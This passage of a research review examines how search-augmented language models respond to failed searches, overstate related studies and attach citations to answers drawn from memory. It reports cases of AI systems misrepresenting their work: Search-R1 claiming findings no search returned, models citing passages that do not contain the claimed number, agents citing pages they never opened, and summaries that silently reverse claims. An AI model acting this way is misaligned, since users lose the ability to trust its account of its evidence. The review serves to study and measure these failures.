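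Search-R1 produced the most misleading replies. This 7-billion-parameter research model was trained to search by a method that rewarded only exact matches with the correct answer, so answering "unknown" was never rewarded. After a refusal, it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of the resulting wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. In one run, it received only four refusals, then wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." Polonius is the father of Laertes in *Hamlet*, so checking the fact would not expose the false claim to have found it. A model that did the same when asked about humidifiers could report finding a trial when every search had failed.

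### How the refusal should be worded

Chandradevan and colleagues compared five messages from the tool. The first column of figures gives the average abstention rate of the two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other columns cover Haiku alone.

| What the tool returned | Three-model average | Haiku, Natural Questions | Haiku, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 24.4% | 15.6% | 40.7% |
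| Ordinary results after a low-confidence warning | 29.2% | 17.5% | 41.3% |
| An empty list | 79.4% | 25.3% | 71.7% |
| A bare code meaning "no result" | 79.5% | 25.3% | 74.0% |
| The code with an explanation | 83.7% | 34.2% | 80.3% |
| The explanation with advice on what to do | 92.5% | 69.6% | 91.7% |

The advice was to consider a different query or to answer "unknown" if the search results could not answer the question. It made the biggest difference for Haiku on Natural Questions, where the model abstained twice as often as with the explanation alone. An explicit option to abstain had a similar effect in the bicameralism experiment.

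The low-confidence warning had little effect because models could still copy from the irrelevant passages. Removing those passages worked much better, even when the tool returned nothing in their place. This matters for products that attach a general caution to their search results.

No wording had much effect on the two strongest models. With the advice included, Sonnet 5.5 abstained on about 5% of the unanswerable questions and Opus 5.5 on about 6%. One likely reason is that an explained refusal only describes the index, so a model can still answer from its training data without contradicting it. The advice does mention answering from the search results, but it appears in the tool's output. Sethi and colleagues note that developers train models to give tool output lower priority than instructions from the system prompt or the user, which helps protect them against malicious web pages. If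 this is the reason, a restriction in the user's message should work better than the same words from a tool. Chandradevan and colleagues didn't test that, and they combined the refusal with the system-prompt instruction only for the Qwen models, which needed it least.

### Detecting a miss without knowing the answer

A real search tool doesn't have the researchers' list of unanswerable questions, so it needs a detector that estimates from the results whether the search has failed. Each detector makes two kinds of error. If it misses a failed search, the agent sees irrelevant passages as before. If it reports a failure when the answer is in the index, an agent that accepts the report may wrongly say there is no answer.

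Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors. The simplest computed 14 statistics from the list of BM25 scores, such as the top score and the gap between the first and later results. They set its threshold on separate questions so that at most 5% of answerable ones would trigger a refusal. With Qwen3-8B, this detector issued at least one refusal on 16% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items and 37% of the HotpotQA items. The model's abstention rate rose to 26% on both datasets, far below the 91% and 97% achieved with perfectly targeted refusals. A detector that read each passage alongside the query raised abstention only to 29% and 32% under the same limit.

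The most sensitive detector was a language model that judged whether each passage could support an answer and discarded those it judged could not. It refused on 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions, and Qwen3-8B abstained on 54% and 57%. However, the detector also refused at least once on 28% and 34% of the answerable questions. These false refusals lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy only slightly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 received them on 52% of the answerable HotpotQA questions, and its share of correct answers dropped from 54.0% to 45.3%.

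For agents that comply with refusals, the detector is the main obstacle. The accuracy reported with perfectly targeted refusals doesn't show this, because those refusals never occur on answerable questions, where they could do harm. Better detectors would help Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 very little, since both mostly answered even when every refusal was justified.

### Correct answers without the requested support

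After an explained refusal, those two models gave the correct answer from memory on 39% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 37% when the tool returned ordinary results. On Natural Questions, Sonnet 5.5 searched more before answering, raising its average number of searches from 2.2 to 4.3. Opus 5.5 didn't search more.

This makes their behavior harder to criticize than Search-R1's. The refusal didn't rule out answering from memory, and a person who asks who wrote a novel usually just wants the name. But an answer from memory wouldn't satisfy a request for a specific kind of evidence, because the search found nothing to support it. If the administrator asks for randomized trials and the model correctly remembers that humid air has some effect, the administrator still has no trial to read. Whether a clear label would make such an answer acceptable is a separate question, and these agents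 had no room to add one because their final answers were limited to a few words.

After the refusal, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered 43% of the questions incorrectly, slightly more than they answered correctly. Most of the rest ended without a usable answer. The scoring somewhat overstates the errors, because a program compared the wording with a list of accepted answers and could mark a correct reply wrong. Even so, users had no supporting passage to help them tell a remembered fact from a mistake.

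The system-prompt instruction didn't separate correct answers from wrong ones well either. It lowered the share of correct answers from 37% to 27%, but the share of wrong answers only from 46% to 41%. That is a bad result for a user who wants as many right answers as possible. For a user who asked only for retrieved evidence, the remaining answers are all failures, including the 27% that are correct.

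Many tests of search agents count a remembered answer as a success. Zhang and colleagues scored their agents this way, and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 114 of 284 questions correctly when they forced it to reply after five useless results. When they didn't force it, it replied at that point only once. By that measure, Haiku should have stopped searching and answered from memory. Improving an agent's score on such a test could easily make it worse at obeying a user's limits on what evidence to use.

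Telling an agent that it may use memory can also make it stop searching too early. Zhang and colleagues added this permission on questions where the search tool would recover after three failures. Qwen3-8B answered 55% of these questions before it had seen any genuine result. The permission made little difference to two other small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Wikipedia questions probably make models' memory look more reliable than it would be for research evidence, because the answers are short and many concern well-known people and works. Models fabricate references much more often on less familiar topics, so they are less likely to remember the result of an obscure trial correctly.

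### Familiar facts and invented documents

If models fall back on memory when evidence is missing, they should do it less when there is nothing to remember. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) is a weak test of this. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, with 12 questions for each. Every article also has ten fictitious versions, which replace the names, dates and numbers with invented ones but keep the structure and logic. Some of the questions ask for information that the document doesn't contain, so the right response is to decline.

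A model might supply the missing fact from memory if the article is genuine, but it can't if the article is fictitious. If memory causes the failures, models should correctly decline more often on the fictitious versions.

Tighidet and colleagues found a hint of this pattern across nine models, but it was not statistically significant. On questions that require reasoning, four models declined correctly more often with fictitious documents and five less often. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct improved by 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 7.6), while OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse by 5.5 points (1.9 to 9.1). Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse by 1.9 points, but its interval includes zero. On simpler questions, which only require finding a stated fact, six of the nine models improved, by at most 2.9 points. The results are compatible with a small effect of memory, no effect, or different effects in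 different models.

The same experiment also shows that models don't simply recite what they remember. When a fictitious document contained the answer and a model got a reasoning question wrong, it gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. However, those models had a document that answered the question, so this doesn't measure what they would do after a failed search.

The index-hole experiment is stronger evidence of fallback to memory, because Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 could hardly have guessed so many answers correctly. But a model can also replace missing evidence without a relevant memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash could not have remembered anything about Sethi and colleagues' fictional company systems, yet it asserted a value in 14% of its responses.

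## How related studies stand in for missing ones

When no humidifier trial exists, the administrator's search may still return a real study of something else, such as the trial of classroom ventilation and arithmetic. Citing that study does no harm if the model states that it found no humidifier trial and that this is the closest work it found. If the model writes that researchers have largely settled the question, the administrator will think the ventilation trial covers much more than it does.

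### Open questions that sound half answered

Zyskind (*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, 2026) tested six leading systems on 40 research questions from highly rated papers at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and reviewers had accepted the papers as new. Zyskind excluded from the search the paper each question came from and anything posted after the conference's submission deadline, so the models could find only earlier work.

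Each system answered every question twice, in separate sessions. For the ordinary answer, the prompt said that the user was about to start a research project and asked whether anyone had already studied the question. For the forced answer, the model had to reply YES or NO and estimate the probability that someone had. It used the papers it had retrieved for the ordinary answer, so different search results can't explain a difference between the two answers.

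Two AI models then labeled each ordinary answer as studied, hedged or open. To count as open, an answer had to state that nobody had studied the question and describe earlier work consistently with that. Hedged answers included those that called the question partly studied, and those that called it open but presented related papers as having done most of the work. The reporting gap, in percentage points, is

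Δ = 100 × [Pr(J = NO) − Pr(C = open)],

where J is the forced judgment and C is the label of the ordinary answer. GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions unstudied but plainly said so for only 8%, which gives a gap of 90 points.

| System | Judged unstudied when forced | Plainly called open in the ordinary answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
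| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

The gap measures consistency rather than accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 has one of the smallest gaps partly because it wrongly judged that 22% of the questions had already been studied.

The models were much better at reporting that a study existed. When Zyskind supplied a paper that answered the question, the six systems plainly reported this in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers. The models also hedged about missing studies when their forced answers showed little doubt. On a separate set of open questions, the forced answer put the probability of prior study at 10% or less in 210 cases, but in 127 of those the ordinary answer still implied that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

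However, a hedged answer can be right, because related work may have answered most of a question that nobody has studied directly. Whether the models misled anyone depends on how much of each question the cited papers covered.

### How much of the question a cited paper covers

Zyskind graded coverage on a scale from 0 to 4, based on the task or setting, the method, the outcome and the study design.

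| Grade | How the paper relates to the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Has nothing to do with it |
| 1 | Shares only the topic |
| 2 | Several core parts are different |
| 3 | Every core part matches except one |
| 4 | Fully answers it |

Each cited paper received two grades, one for how much the model claimed it covered and one for how much it actually covered. GPT-6 Astra assigned the second grade without seeing the model's answer. A near-match claim puts the paper at 3 or 4, and it is wrong if the paper's actual grade is 2 or less. The ventilation trial would probably get a 2 for actual coverage, because it tests a different intervention and measures a different outcome.

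On the 40 questions, 34 of the 43 near-match claims were wrong, so the hedging was misleading, at least where it relied on such claims. When the systems checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

Using an AI grader is a weakness, especially since the grader, Astra, was also one of the systems tested. Leaving out Astra's own answers changes little, because the other five systems rejected 25 of their 28 wrong claims. But models from the same few companies could share a mistaken idea of what counts as a core part, and no human experts graded the papers.

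Zyskind built a larger set of questions from ones that published papers had answered, by changing one core part, changing two, or moving the question to a distant field. Three of the systems made 138 wrong near-match claims about questions with two changes or a new field, and 109 of these were about the paper the question came from. When a paper deserved only a 2, the models called it a near match 48% of the time if it was the source paper and 6% if it wasn't. They seem to have noticed that the source paper resembled the question and overlooked the differences.

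The separate checks rejected 120 of the 138 wrong claims but kept 230 of the 245 correct claims about questions with one change.

When a paper differed from the question in several ways, the models still called it a near match 18% to 24% of the time, and this rate changed little with the question's distance from published work. But close papers become rarer as that distance grows, so these overstatements make up a larger share of the near-match claims. A model's claim to have found a nearly identical study is therefore most likely to be wrong when the user asks about a neglected subject.

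### The pull of the closest paper

To test whether closely related work causes the hedging, Zyskind gave the six systems 40 open questions, each with a list of four papers. One version of the list included the source paper, and the other replaced it with a paper that shared only the topic. With the replacement, hedging fell from 61% to 33%, while the share of questions that the models judged open when forced to decide fell only from 97% to 91%.

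Some of that hedging was reasonable, because half the questions differed from the source paper in only one part, so the paper had already studied most of what they asked about. Astra's hedging fell by 80 points on those questions and by only 25 points on questions with two changes. The experiment shows that a close paper causes hedging, but the coverage grades are better evidence that models hedge too much.

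The effect also varied by company. Hedging fell by about 50 points for each OpenAI system, but only 12 for Claude Sonnet and 5 for Fable, and it rose by 2 for Opus. Memory may explain part of this, because the Anthropic models remembered most of the papers that Zyskind had removed. Across all six systems, the replacement reduced hedging by 47 points when the model didn't remember the paper and by 14 when it did. A related study can therefore shape an answer even if the search doesn't return it.

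More capable models had larger gaps. Zyskind gave 22 models identical papers and compared each one's gap with its score on a public capability index. The correlation between the two rankings was +0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.94). This is partly because weaker models more often misjudged open questions as studied, which shrinks the gap. But more capable models also plainly called fewer of the 40 conference questions open (correlation −0.75), so better judgment doesn't explain the whole pattern. Among the 16 current models, the correlation with the gap was weaker, at +0.59 (interval 0.07 to 0.89).

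Plausible questions had a similar effect to closely related papers. Zyskind put real technical terms into a fixed template to make open questions that ranged from nonsense to plausible gaps in the literature. The share of answers implying that the question had been at least partly studied rose from 1% for nonsense questions to 7% for far-fetched ones and 19% for plausible ones. Somebody could well have tested whether humidifiers affect spelling, so that question is a harder case than an absurd one.

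### Writing the answer from the judgment

Since the models usually judged correctly, Zyskind built new answers from their judgments. Each answer follows a fixed template. It gives the model's YES or NO first, then uses the model's own checks of the papers to explain what the closest one leaves unanswered, and lists the others as related work. For Astra, the share of answers that plainly called the question open rose from 8% to 95%. When all six systems worked from the same lists of papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%.

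The template guarantees part of the improvement because it begins with the judgment. The improvement does show that one model can supply everything a clear answer needs and still write an unclear one.

Asking the models to state their judgment first helped much less. Their opening agreed with the separate judgment 91% of the time, but clear reporting rose only from 52% to 63%. The models then described earlier work in ways that made the question sound partly answered. A user who adds "start with yes or no" should therefore expect a clearer first sentence, but the rest of the answer may still be misleading.

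Asking which published studies had addressed a question and what they had found worked almost as well as the template. When Zyskind tried this on 30 open questions, Astra's share of clear answers rose from 3% to 80%, compared with 83% for the template, and Sonnet's rose from 47% to 90%, compared with 93%. This wording makes the model report what each study found, which probably makes it harder to present a related study's result as an answer. The administrator's request for trials is closer to this wording than to a general question about whether anyone has studied the subject.

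"Is this research question novel?" was the worst of the five phrasings Zyskind tested, producing gaps of 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. Novelty differs from whether a study exists, since an unstudied question can still add little. In another test, the models' novelty grades correctly ranked a random pair of one studied and one open question 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their estimates of the probability that a prior study existed ranked such pairs correctly 84% of the time.

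Models' judgments of novelty are also unstable. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked six somewhat older models which of two research ideas was more novel. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the identical pairs. A model forced to choose can therefore give a definite but unreliable answer, and forcing an answer is safer when the question is whether a study exists than when it is whether an idea is new.

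The hedging's effect on what people do is less clear. Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and advise on whether to pursue the project. The models recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work after 84% of the answers that didn't plainly call the question open, and after 23% of those that did. They recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. With the rebuilt answers, one pair of AI readers recommended such an explanation about as often as before (49%, compared with 52%), while another pair did so much less often (39%, compared with 70%). Real researchers might react differently, and so might an administrator untrained in judging how close two studies are.

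### When the answering study is the one that is missing

The template would make matters worse if the model's judgment were wrong. To test this, Zyskind gave Astra and Sonnet 40 questions that a published paper had answered, along with only four papers on the same topic and no search tool. Astra gave false nulls on 42% of the questions, plainly calling them open, and Sonnet did so on 15%.

Astra avoided many other mistakes because it remembered the missing paper. When asked separately, it could name the paper for 26 of the questions, and it correctly judged that 92% of those had been studied. For the 14 questions whose paper it couldn't name, it judged that only 21% had been studied. Models are least likely to remember obscure trials, so the administrator would probably encounter these mistakes more often than a researcher asking about well-known work.

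Sonnet's results show the danger of relying on the forced judgment. When forced to judge, Sonnet wrongly called 45% of the questions unstudied, three times the share it plainly called open in ordinary answers. A template that repeated those judgments would have replaced many usefully cautious answers with confident, wrong ones.

The best argument for some hedging is that real searches miss many relevant studies. A model should therefore say that its search may have overlooked a paper, but it should not hedge about the papers it found, because it can read them. In the ordinary answers, the models mostly exaggerated what the papers had done.

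### Real but ineligible studies in medicine

Most of Zyskind's questions concern machine learning, where papers are free to read and a new study often differs from an older one by a single component. Peer review and searches can miss earlier work, so a few of the questions described as open may already have been answered. Medicine is a useful comparison because systematic reviewers record which studies they rejected and why.

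*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots with web search on 20 questions from recent reviews by Cochrane, an organization known for its strict reviews of medical evidence. The researchers told the chatbots to find primary studies and not to use reviews, guidelines or commentaries. Across 720 responses, the Cochrane reviewers had included an average of 61.9% of the studies in each response and had considered but excluded 11.4%. The other 26.7% appeared in neither list.

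The chatbots cited 143 different studies that the reviewers had excluded. The reviewers had rejected 37 of them for their design, for example because they were not randomized, and 34 because the treatment or the way it was used was ineligible. Others had an unsuitable comparison group or the wrong patients. An administrator who wrote "only randomized trials" could have rejected many of those 37 for the same reason.

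These figures don't show that 11.4% of the citations were substitutions, because the prompts were broader than the reviewers' criteria. A study could fail the review and still fairly answer the question as typed. Liu and colleagues also didn't assess the 26.7% on neither list, which could include new eligible trials as well as irrelevant ones. Claude Sonnet 5's responses contain a clearer breach of the instructions, since 17 of the 240 included a statement that it had used a review to find or verify studies.

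Fabrication was rare, with 23 citations matching no real publication and 7,676 matching one. It was also rare in *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), which tested three openly available models on unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% of the models' 4,863 citations pointed to no real publication. An AI judge compared the titles and abstracts of 4,649 of the real citations with the claims they accompanied, and rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. A second AI judge rated 10.6% as not supporting it.

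The partially supporting citations (46.7%) matter more here than the non-supporting ones (15.9%). Some of the non-supporting citations were to the wrong paper, such as an eye study attached to a claim about vaccines, and a user can spot that mistake from the title. Partial support is much harder to notice because the paper is on the right subject, so the user has to compare what the researchers tested with what the model claims.

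### Passages that name only the category

Related evidence can also lead a model to a specific answer that the source doesn't give. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, studied passages that give a correct but too general answer. For example, one question is which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The database answer is a particular inherited form of hyperlipidemia, or high blood fats, but the passage says only that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia.

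The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions with five closely related diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". Each question came with a page about a drug. Some pages named the disease, some named only its broader family, and others named neither. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters declined to answer much less often when the page named only the family than when it named neither. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, declined 55.3% of the questions when the page named only the family, compared with 83.8% when it named neither. When the three models did answer, they were right 84% to 95% of the time if the page named the disease, but only 45% to 59% if it named just the family.

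The questions in these groups involved different facts, so Rayeed and colleagues also compared each model's responses with and without the page. A page that mentioned neither raised how often the models declined by 28.5 points, while one that named the family raised it by only 14.7. Almost none of this 13.8-point difference came from Qwen2.5-7B, which already declined the family questions less often without a page.

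A second experiment kept the facts the same. It used 130 pages that named the disease and either replaced the name with that of the disease's family or deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Neither version contained the answer, yet the models declined to answer 17.4 points less often when the page gave the family name. All three models showed this effect, including Qwen2.5-7B, so this experiment is stronger evidence that the family name itself encourages guessing.

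The rate at which models declined to answer fell by 17 to 18 points for families of up to 20 diseases and by 6.5 points for larger families, though the 6.5-point drop could be chance. Zyskind's systems likewise hedged more when the nearest paper was closer. In both experiments, the models were less likely to say that the answer was missing when the evidence came closer to it.

Rayeed and colleagues instructed models to decline whenever the page named only a broad category. The rate of declining rose by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the disease, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points. The instruction made the models more likely to decline in general, but no better at distinguishing a category from an answer. A 14-billion-parameter model was no more accurate than the 7-billion one on pages that named only the family, and the models' confidence poorly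 predicted which guesses were right. The effect also appeared with questions about which species eat, infect or pollinate others, where accuracy fell to 22–28%, close to chance.

The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem by offering the model five specific answers. Without the options, no model gave the exact disease from a page that named only the disease family, and 17.5% to 45.0% of the answers gave the family name instead, which is what the page supports. The scoring was also sometimes too strict. Several models chose Legionnaires' disease for the antibiotic moxifloxacin, a real use that the database doesn't list.

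Related but wrong evidence can be worse than none. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), a model had to cite the legal provision that answered a question. It was right 47.0% of the time with no documents, but only 37.7% when given random articles from the correct act. The plausible but wrong articles displaced provisions that the model could have cited from memory.

Some related passages don't have this effect. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models passages that ranked highly in a search but lacked the answer. When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions, but they answered 41.6% when one passage contained a planted false answer.

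That 1% is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, in which most agents answered from similar passages. The output format may explain the difference, because Setiawan required every output to include a choice between "answer" and "abstain". Even when not told to abstain, the models seldom answered from insufficient passages, except for one model on one set of questions. Zyskind's forced judgments were also much clearer than the ordinary answers. Making a model decide whether the evidence is enough before it writes may therefore help more than telling it to be careful.

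In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found that search lowered correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7% on average, but that models abstained more when the results included negative evidence. A review reporting that a search for humidifier trials found none might therefore do more to prevent substitution than several good trials of ventilation.

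## Answers from memory that carry a citation

Even when a search returns the right study, the model may write its answer from memory and then cite the study because the two seem to agree.

### Agreement and origin

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the model retrieved the document and the document causally affected what the model wrote. The usual failure, which they call post-rationalization, is that the model answers from memory and then looks for a retrieved document that appears to fit.

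Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. A model that learned the answer in training might cite the first document because it matches that answer. The citation is correct but post-rationalized, and it looks the same as a faithful one. If the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", a reader can catch the mistake by opening the document.

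Wallat and colleagues looked for this kind of word matching in Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended them to other documents. These phrases are not evidence on their own. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had classified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The tests were designed to provoke bad citations, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. They also don't show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have taken the fact from one document and cited another.

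Some evidence suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other. When the question was about Uganda's capital, copying the values at the word "Uganda" was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less. They conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on whether the same name appears in both the question and the document. They tested one small model on questions built from a template.

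### Changing a date in the sources

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answers came from the retrieved passages or from its memory. They found a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages and their titles, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the new number, and its memory if it repeated the original. They discarded cases where the second answer contained neither number and cases where the question itself contained the original.

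One question was when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The researchers changed the starting date in the passages from 1037 to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote, "The Seljuk Empire began in 1037 when Tughril Beg founded it", and cited two passages, although no passage now contained that date. But when they changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967, the model used the false date from the passages and answered June 29, 1967.

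Six models were tested on 800 factual questions. The table shows how often they answered from memory, and how often answers from memory and other answers carried a citation.

| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage-based answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 (17%) | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 (44%) | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 (95%) | 94% |
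| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 (100%) | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 (89%) | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 (94%) | 98% |

The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no help in determining whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

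Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often, probably because they have memorized more. The difference between the smallest and largest models is clear, but those among the three largest are less certain. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory almost twice as often as the similarly sized Qwen model.

### What the percentages measure

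The share of answers from memory depends heavily on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when they moved the date by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at the standard 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the shares were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. A model is right to reject an impossible date, so Abbas and colleagues regard the smallest change as the best guide to where an answer came from. The date in the Seljuk example moved by an extreme 829 years because their program recognized only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years, but such errors barely affected the overall rate.

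In 140 answers, about a quarter of its total, the largest Qwen model reported the planted number, gave the one from memory and disputed the source. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year of 2029 and warned that the dates might be wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these as passage-based answers, but the table's last column leaves them out. Such an answer is arguably the best response to a suspicious source, because it tells the user what the source says and why it may be wrong.

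An earlier version of the test overstated how often models answered from memory because the researchers had edited the passages but not their titles. A model could read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have remembered it. Correcting this error reduced the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The test shows which source the model follows when memory and passage disagree, but in ordinary use they mostly agree. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of 425 claims, and in 191 of those 220 cases it still followed the edited passage. This doesn't show whether its first answer came from memory or from the unedited passage, since both gave the same number.

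Another common test removes the source instead of editing it, and counts the source as influential only if the answer changes. By that standard, roughly half of these claims didn't depend on the passages, compared with 8.2% under the editing test. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Removing sources can also reveal influence that the citations omit. In one example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model cited exactly the two documents it should have, yet removing any one of seven uncited documents changed its answer or its choice of citations.

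Memory can help a model read a document even when the answer doesn't come from memory. Tighidet and colleagues found that all nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions when invented names and numbers replaced familiar ones, even though the models rarely recited the real-world answer. A clean division between remembered and retrieved claims therefore results partly from how the test is designed.

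### Why support checkers miss it

The standard way to verify citations automatically is to have a second model judge whether the cited passage implies the claim. Abbas and colleagues measured how often such checkers rated a random remembered claim as less well supported than a random passage-based one. Guessing would score 0.5. Their main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, never reliably different from chance. Four checkers, each tested on all six models, averaged 0.53.

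Abbas and colleagues blame post-rationalization itself. If a model chooses a passage because it agrees with the answer, the citation will pass even a perfect test of whether the two agree. This argument is sound for ordinary use.

However, it doesn't explain the result, because the passages and the remembered claims disagreed. The edit had removed the original number from every passage, so a good checker should have noticed that a claim containing 1037 cited a passage containing 1866. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 remembered claims cited a passage that contained the claimed number, while 96.5% of the passage-based claims with citations did. The checker nevertheless gave the remembered claims a higher average support score, 0.329 compared with 0.214.

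The experiment shows that these checkers overlook changed numbers. The stronger conclusion, that checking whether a passage supports a claim can't reveal where the claim came from, rests only on the argument. A program that searched the cited passage for the number would have caught all 35 claims, but only because the researchers had introduced a contradiction. When the model's memory and the passage agree, that program would find nothing wrong.

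### A better signal that is still too weak

A more successful method compares how certain the model is about the disputed number with and without the passages. The uncertainty at that point in the answer is the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each possible next fragment of text. If the passages greatly reduce H, they probably supplied the number. If the model was already certain without them, it may have remembered it.

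This method averaged 0.79 on the same scale, where guessing scores 0.5. Similar comparisons over a whole sentence averaged 0.67 to 0.70, because most of the words in a sentence give no information about where the number came from. Measuring certainty only with the passages present was no better than chance for five of the six models, since a model then appears equally certain of a number it remembered and one it just read.

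The detector was also told which number was in dispute when it scored 0.79. On Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when it had to search the whole answer for suspicious numbers. The method also detects which information a model has learned, not which information it used for its answer. It scored only 0.65 on claims that Qwen2.5-7B could make without the passages, where this difference is hardest to detect.

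Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of its mistakes. Let p be the share of flagged claims that really came from memory, and let c be how many times worse it is to miss a remembered claim than to flag a sound one. The average gain per flag is

pc − (1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than 1/(1 + c). If both mistakes are equally bad, more than half the flags must be right, and the best detector reached 45%. If a missed claim is five times worse, one correct flag in six is enough. Flagging then reduced the total cost for Qwen2.5-14B by up to 46%, but only by marking 35% of claims as suspect. A reader with five citations to check might as well open all of them.

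In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of nine open models, of up to 32 billion parameters, with and without a document. They could distinguish documents the models had probably seen in training from newer ones, with scores of 0.71 to 0.95. But a model that saw a document in training may still answer by reading it rather than from memory, so Yu and colleagues don't offer this method as a check on individual answers.

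### Evidence on frontier models

Abbas and colleagues tested only open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Their detector needs probabilities that the companies behind the leading models don't release. The editing test needs only a second answer, so researchers could run it on any model. Several 2026 experiments on larger models are similar, but none combines edited passages with citations.

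The most reassuring study is *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which showed five models a sentence that contradicted a known fact, such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In a smaller test with an instruction to answer only from the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. This suggests that a user's restriction works well when the document states an answer, though the test didn't include documents that lacked one.

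The models followed the sentence less often when they had already given their own answer in an earlier turn. Claude then followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, falling to about 71% for the best-known facts. Search agents may also form their own answer before they see the evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the queries of several large agents and found that more than half began with an idea from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

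Research agents also open few of the pages they cite. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 opened 0.2% to 2.3% of the links it cited, depending on the set of questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1.1% to 3.5%. Two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, opened 9% to 30%. The models therefore often cited a study after seeing only the search results. Those results include extracts from the pages, so the low rates don't prove that the claims came from memory.

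Models can also replace what a document says with what they believe. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with the model's beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 66.7% of the documents that contradicted its beliefs, 32.3 percentage points less than for those that agreed with them. On safety-related topics, it usually failed by refusing, which a user can see, and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. These documents often contained misinformation or prejudice, so the rates are probably much lower for ordinary trials.

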